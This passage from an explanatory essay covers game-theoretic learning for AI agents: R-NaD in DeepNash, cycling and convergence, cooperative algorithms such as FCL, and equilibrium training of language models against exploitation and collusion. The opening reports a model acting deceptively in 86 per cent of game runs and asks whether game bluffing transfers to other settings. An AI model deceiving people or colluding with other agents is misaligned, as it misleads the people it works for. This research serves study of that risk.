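Bluffing in a game may be different because the rules allow it. Anthropic describes "inoculation prompting" on its Alignment Science Blog, in which researchers add a prompt during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour. This can stop the behaviour from spreading once the prompt is removed. The rules of Stratego or Werewolf might work like such a prompt, with the model learning from them that bluffing belongs to the game. Testing this conjecture would mean training otherwise identical models,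 some on games that permit bluffing and others on games that forbid it.

There is evidence of transfer in the opposite direction, from training outside games to behaviour in them. Casey and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-27B, which acted deceptively in 86 per cent of its runs as the informed agent. A version with honesty training that other researchers had developed outside games did so in 6 per cent. If that training can change how a model plays, it is risky to assume that what a model learns from playing won't affect its behaviour elsewhere.

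## Whether methods for finding equilibria help agents cooperate

Agents learning together often fail to settle on any way of playing, and the equilibrium-finding research behind DeepNash addresses this problem. It is less clear that solving it helps agents cooperate.

### Why self-play can circle an equilibrium

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to show heads or tails with equal probability, since an opponent could exploit any other strategy.

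Suppose the second player shows heads too often. The first learns to show heads as well, so the second does better by switching to tails. The first then switches to tails too, and the second goes back to heads. Each player keeps improving against the other's current play, but their strategies circle the equilibrium without reaching it.

In replicator dynamics, a standard model of gradual learning, actions that do better than average become more likely. In matching pennies, this process never changes the product x(1−x)y(1−y), where x and y are the two players' chances of showing heads. The product is 0.0625 at the equilibrium and smaller everywhere else. Players who start at x = 0.8 and y = 0.5 have a product of 0.04, so they can never reach the equilibrium.

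Mathematicians call this behaviour Poincaré recurrence, which means that almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often (*A geometric decomposition of finite games*, 2024). In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), Perolat, Munos and colleagues extended earlier results about one-move games to two-player zero-sum games with hidden information and many moves. Real training moves in finite steps and can also diverge or become chaotic, as Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues note in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025).

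An older remedy is to average all the strategies used during training. In two-player zero-sum games, this average can approach an equilibrium even while the current strategy circles it. But averaging is awkward with neural networks, because researchers must either store every past network or train another one to imitate the average, which introduces errors. It would be simpler if the latest strategy itself converged.

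### How R-NaD makes learning settle

Perolat, Munos and colleagues did this by changing the rewards. Their idea became Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), the algorithm in DeepNash. R-NaD repeats three steps.

The first step chooses a reference strategy and penalises each player for departing from it. If a player takes action a while the opponent takes action b, the player's modified reward is

r(a, b) − η log[π(a) / π_ref(a)] + η log[π′(b) / π′_ref(b)]

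Here r is the ordinary reward, π(a) is the player's current probability of choosing a, and π_ref(a) is the reference probability. Primed symbols are the same quantities for the opponent. The number η sets the strength of the penalty. The last term gives each player whatever the other loses through the penalty, which keeps the game zero-sum.

In the second step, the players learn in this modified game until they settle. Each action's probability changes at the rate

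dπ(a)/dt = π(a) [Q(a) − average Q]

where Q(a) is the action's expected modified reward. This is the same kind of learning that went in circles before, but the penalty now pulls it inwards. A measure of the distance to the settled point shrinks exponentially, at a rate of at least η.

The settled point is not yet an equilibrium of the original game, because the penalty biases it towards the reference. The third step therefore makes that point the new reference and repeats the process.

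In matching pennies, heads earns the first player 2y−1 on average and tails earns the opposite, a difference of 2(2y−1). Learning settles when the penalty exactly cancels this difference. Writing logit p for log[p/(1−p)] and setting η = 0.2, as Perolat and colleagues do in the DeepNash paper, gives two equations:

logit x = logit x_ref + 10(2y−1)

logit y = logit y_ref − 10(2x−1)

Their example starts from a reference of 0.999 for both players and first settles at 0.896 and 0.263. The later rows below come from solving the equations again, using each settled point as the next reference. Exploitability here is the average amount a best-responding opponent would win per game, playing each role half the time.

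| Round | First player's chance of heads (x) | Second player's chance of heads (y) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.896 | 0.263 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.386 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.477 | 0.501 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.499 | 0.505 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.501 | 0.500 | under 0.01 |

A larger η makes each round settle faster and more reliably, but it also keeps the result closer to the reference, so the players may need more rounds.

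The convergence proof covers monotone games, a class that includes all two-player zero-sum games. To guarantee exact convergence, the proof also requires an equilibrium in which every action has some chance of being played. DeepNash replaces the exact calculations with neural networks and sampled games, so its convergence is an empirical finding. Nobody has measured its exploitability directly, because finding the best response to it in Stratego would take too much computation.

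### What this offers safety

Learning that converges would be valuable outside games. Hammond and colleagues give the example of second-price auctions, whose rules are meant to make honest bidding the best strategy. When automated bidders adapt to one another, their bids may never converge to what the goods are worth to them, in which case the auction loses this property. In the same report, they warn that chaotic learning can become the norm as the number of agents grows, although they knew of no such behaviour in frontier AI systems.

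Even simple programs can destabilise each other. In the talk *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer described two Amazon booksellers whose software set prices automatically. One priced a book just below its competitor, while the other charged about 1.27 times its competitor's price. Each cycle therefore raised both prices by about a quarter, and the book reached roughly $24 million before anyone intervened.

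The second benefit is that an equilibrium strategy guarantees a worst-case outcome in two-player zero-sum games. This is useful for a system that defends a computer network, and Rudolph and colleagues list network security and intrusion response among the uses of equilibrium-finding algorithms.

The guarantee for the finished strategy holds whatever the opponent does, but the proof that learning will settle assumes that both players learn in the prescribed way. Hammond and colleagues point out that many convergence results make this kind of assumption and that it is unrealistic in practice. If only one of the booksellers had used R-NaD, the proof would not have ensured stable prices.

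It is also uncertain how much R-NaD itself contributes. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven learning algorithms on five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, including Liar's Dice and versions of noughts and crosses with hidden moves. Over 7,000 training runs, R-NaD usually did worse than three general-purpose policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions, though it sometimes matched them.

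This counts against R-NaD more than against the idea behind it. The three successful methods also discourage extreme strategies and limit the size of each update, and the researchers encouraged randomness more strongly than is usual in single-agent training. One of the three, magnetic mirror descent, was inspired by Perolat's 2021 work and penalises distance from a reference strategy, much as R-NaD does.

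Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their games are fairly similar and that each run stopped after 10 million steps, when the algorithms were still improving. But results in larger games support the same conclusion. Ataraxos, the Stratego program that surpassed DeepNash, uses strong regularisation and large updates early in training, then reduces both together. Sokota and colleagues say that matching the two in this way damps the cycles. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Straka, Lisý and Schmid used plain policy-gradient self-play to train an agent for a strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

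The Generals.io agent consistently played better with a running average of its parameters than with the latest ones. Training may have still been cycling around a good strategy without settling on it, but averaging could also have helped by smoothing out ordinary noise.

Theory has begun to support this practice. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play finds a regularised equilibrium in such games. The proof applies to the best strategy found during training, which may not be the last, and it too covers only two-player zero-sum games.

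### Stable outcomes that are bad for everyone

Convergence can do harm in games that are not zero-sum, which will include most interactions between AI agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma introduced earlier, defecting always scores half a point more than cooperating. If both players follow R-NaD's three steps with η = 0.2, each round therefore adds 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 to the log-odds of defecting. Players who start at fifty-fifty quickly converge on mutual defection, each defecting with a probability of 92 per cent after one round, 99.3 per cent after two and 99.9 per cent after three.

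Perolat and colleagues built the algorithm for zero-sum play, so this calculation is not a criticism of it. In the apple game, too, the only equilibrium among the strategies the agents learned was bad for the group.

Conitzer gives an example of two AI agents whose objectives are each very close to what people want but differ slightly from one another. Some outcomes of their game are very good for everyone, but its only equilibrium is the worst possible outcome. Conitzer says that typical learning algorithms will reach that equilibrium if each agent maximises its own objective.

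The traveller's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, works in a similar way. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers are equal, both players receive that many points. If not, both receive the lower number, with a bonus of 2 for the player who named it and a penalty of 2 for the other. If both name 100, each receives 100 points, but either could get 101 by naming 99 instead. The same incentive to go one lower applies at every shared number above 2. If both players follow it down to 2, each receives 98 points fewer than if both had named 100, all for the chance of a 2-point bonus.

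In games with several equilibria, agents may also follow incompatible conventions, as when one drives on the left and another on the right. A single developer who trains all the agents for a shared goal may be able to manage this. For example, Ataraxos set new records in the card game dou dizhu, in which two players cooperate against a third without talking. But when agents come from different developers, a method that guarantees that each finds some equilibrium doesn't guarantee that they will find a good one together.

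### Making cooperation an equilibrium

Repeated play can support cooperation because players can punish defection later. Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2020) used this in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (FCL), an algorithm for agents that do not know the game in advance. They aimed for a learning equilibrium, in which players choose learning algorithms instead of individual moves and no player gains in the long run by being the only one to switch.

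An FCL agent estimates three things as it plays: how the group can earn the most in total, how much each player could gain by defecting, and how the others could hold a defector's reward down. It normally cooperates, and the players rotate their roles so that everyone earns the same on average. If a player defects, the others punish it for K rounds, where

K = ⌈(V_d − V_c) / (V_c − V_r)⌉

V_c is a player's payoff for cooperating, V_d is its payoff for defecting, and V_r is the most it can get while the others punish it. The brackets mean rounding up. The top of the fraction is the gain from defecting once, and the bottom is the loss from each round of punishment, so K is the number of rounds of punishment needed to cancel the gain.

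In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. A lone defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. K is therefore (0 − (−1)) / (−1 − (−2)) = 1. A defector gets 0 and then −2, an average of −1, the same as it would have earned by cooperating. Adding one more round of punishment lowers that average to about −1.33, and the researchers found that the extra round made FCL considerably more robust.

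"Foolproof Cooperative Learning" tests its algorithm, FCL, on four simple payoff games and four small grid worlds, averaging results over 20 runs. Two selfish learning algorithms never earned more against FCL than another FCL agent did. In rock-paper-scissors, where there is nothing to gain from cooperation, FCL learned to play at random, and all players averaged a payoff of zero.

In another test, three players had a cake to share. If all three shared, each received a third, but a lone robber could get half. The punishment for robbing was to poison the cake. A selfish Q-learning agent facing two FCL agents learned to share and earned as much as an FCL agent would have in its place.

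These results show that an algorithm can be cooperative without being easy to exploit, which R-NaD was not designed to achieve. But FCL requires conditions that may not hold for AI agents working for different people. The game must be symmetric, meaning no player has an individual advantage. Every agent must see all the others' actions and rewards. The agents must also communicate, partly so they can tell planned exploration from a real defection. In the tests, they did this by sharing the random seed that determined when to explore.

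The guarantee also covers only one defector at a time. Two agents that defect together could divide the gains, and Jacq and colleagues leave this case to future work. They say their definition of symmetry covers most common-pool resource games, including the kind studied in 2017. However, FCL stores its estimates in tables, which would be impractical for the apple game. The agents in that game also could not tell one another apart.

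Clifton and Riché (2020) relax one of these requirements in *Towards cooperation in learning games*. Their learning tit-for-tat agents see the other player's actions but not the probabilities behind them. The agents run a statistical test of whether those actions fit a cooperative learner better than an arbitrary one, and punish the other player for one episode if the actions fail the test. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game, the agents learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and with an opponent that knew the test and tried to cheat without failing it.

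Agents could still gain a little by cheating in the short run. Clifton and Riché ran 4,000-step games in which one side chose how sensitive its test should be and the other chose whether to exploit it. In equilibrium, the side running the test averaged −1.23 and its opponent −1.08. Both did better than under mutual defection, which gives −2, and over longer periods they converged to cooperation. Punishing a persistently selfish learner also leaves the punisher with a low payoff.

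Learning tit-for-tat still assumes that the agents know each other's rewards, and an agent may have reason to misreport what it wants. Even if the agents report honestly, the people who deploy them need to agree on what counts as a good joint result. In FCL's symmetric games, equal shares are an obvious choice. But if one side contributes more or has better alternatives, the two sides may disagree about what is fair, and each agent could then punish the other for falling short of its own side's standard.

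AI agents may have options that people lack. Conitzer mentions programs that can read each other's source code. Like punishment, this changes the game so that cooperation can be an equilibrium, even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. He describes the basic idea as very theoretical and "probably very brittle", though researchers are working on more robust versions.

### Equilibrium methods for language models

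Researchers have started to apply equilibrium ideas to language models, drawing to some extent on Perolat's work. Rudolph and colleagues list language-model alignment and red teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a system misbehave, among the applications of older equilibrium-finding algorithms. One family they discuss includes PSRO, a method Perolat co-authored that builds a collection of strategies by repeatedly training a best response to the existing ones.

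A more direct connection to safety appears in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026). Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda cite PSRO and exploitability descent, another method with Perolat as a co-author, and observe that both aim only to make strategies hard to exploit. They argue that this is not enough because a cartel can also be a stable equilibrium. Their method, SEPO, trains a language model to maximise

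u − λ_e e − λ_c c − λ_x x

where u is the model's expected payoff, e measures how much adversarial opponents gain from it, c measures harmful collusion, and x measures costs to others. The λ weights set the importance of each penalty. The two cited methods informed the first penalty, but SEPO does not use R-NaD. It uses a common reinforcement-learning method for language models.

The researchers trained two small models, Gemma 4 E4B-it and Qwen 3.5-4B, on five games. They first had the models imitate expert strategies, which made them too cooperative and easier to exploit. SEPO then reversed this, and it improved on the original models' safety scores in four of the games. SEPO estimates exploitability against a fixed set of opponents, so a cleverer opponent could still find a weakness that these scores miss.

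The clearest success came in Kuhn Poker, a tiny version of poker, where none of the adversarial opponents gained an advantage over either trained model. To achieve this, the researchers had to penalise departures from a reference model much more heavily than in the other games, because the models' betting otherwise became degenerate. R-NaD uses a similar penalty, but its reference changes during training.

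However, Kuhn Poker is a two-player zero-sum game, and the researchers gave zero weight to collusion and costs to others. The result therefore supports equilibrium methods in the kind of game where their value was already clearest. In preliminary runs on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the exploitability score fell only from about 0.33 to 0.312 after 35 training steps.
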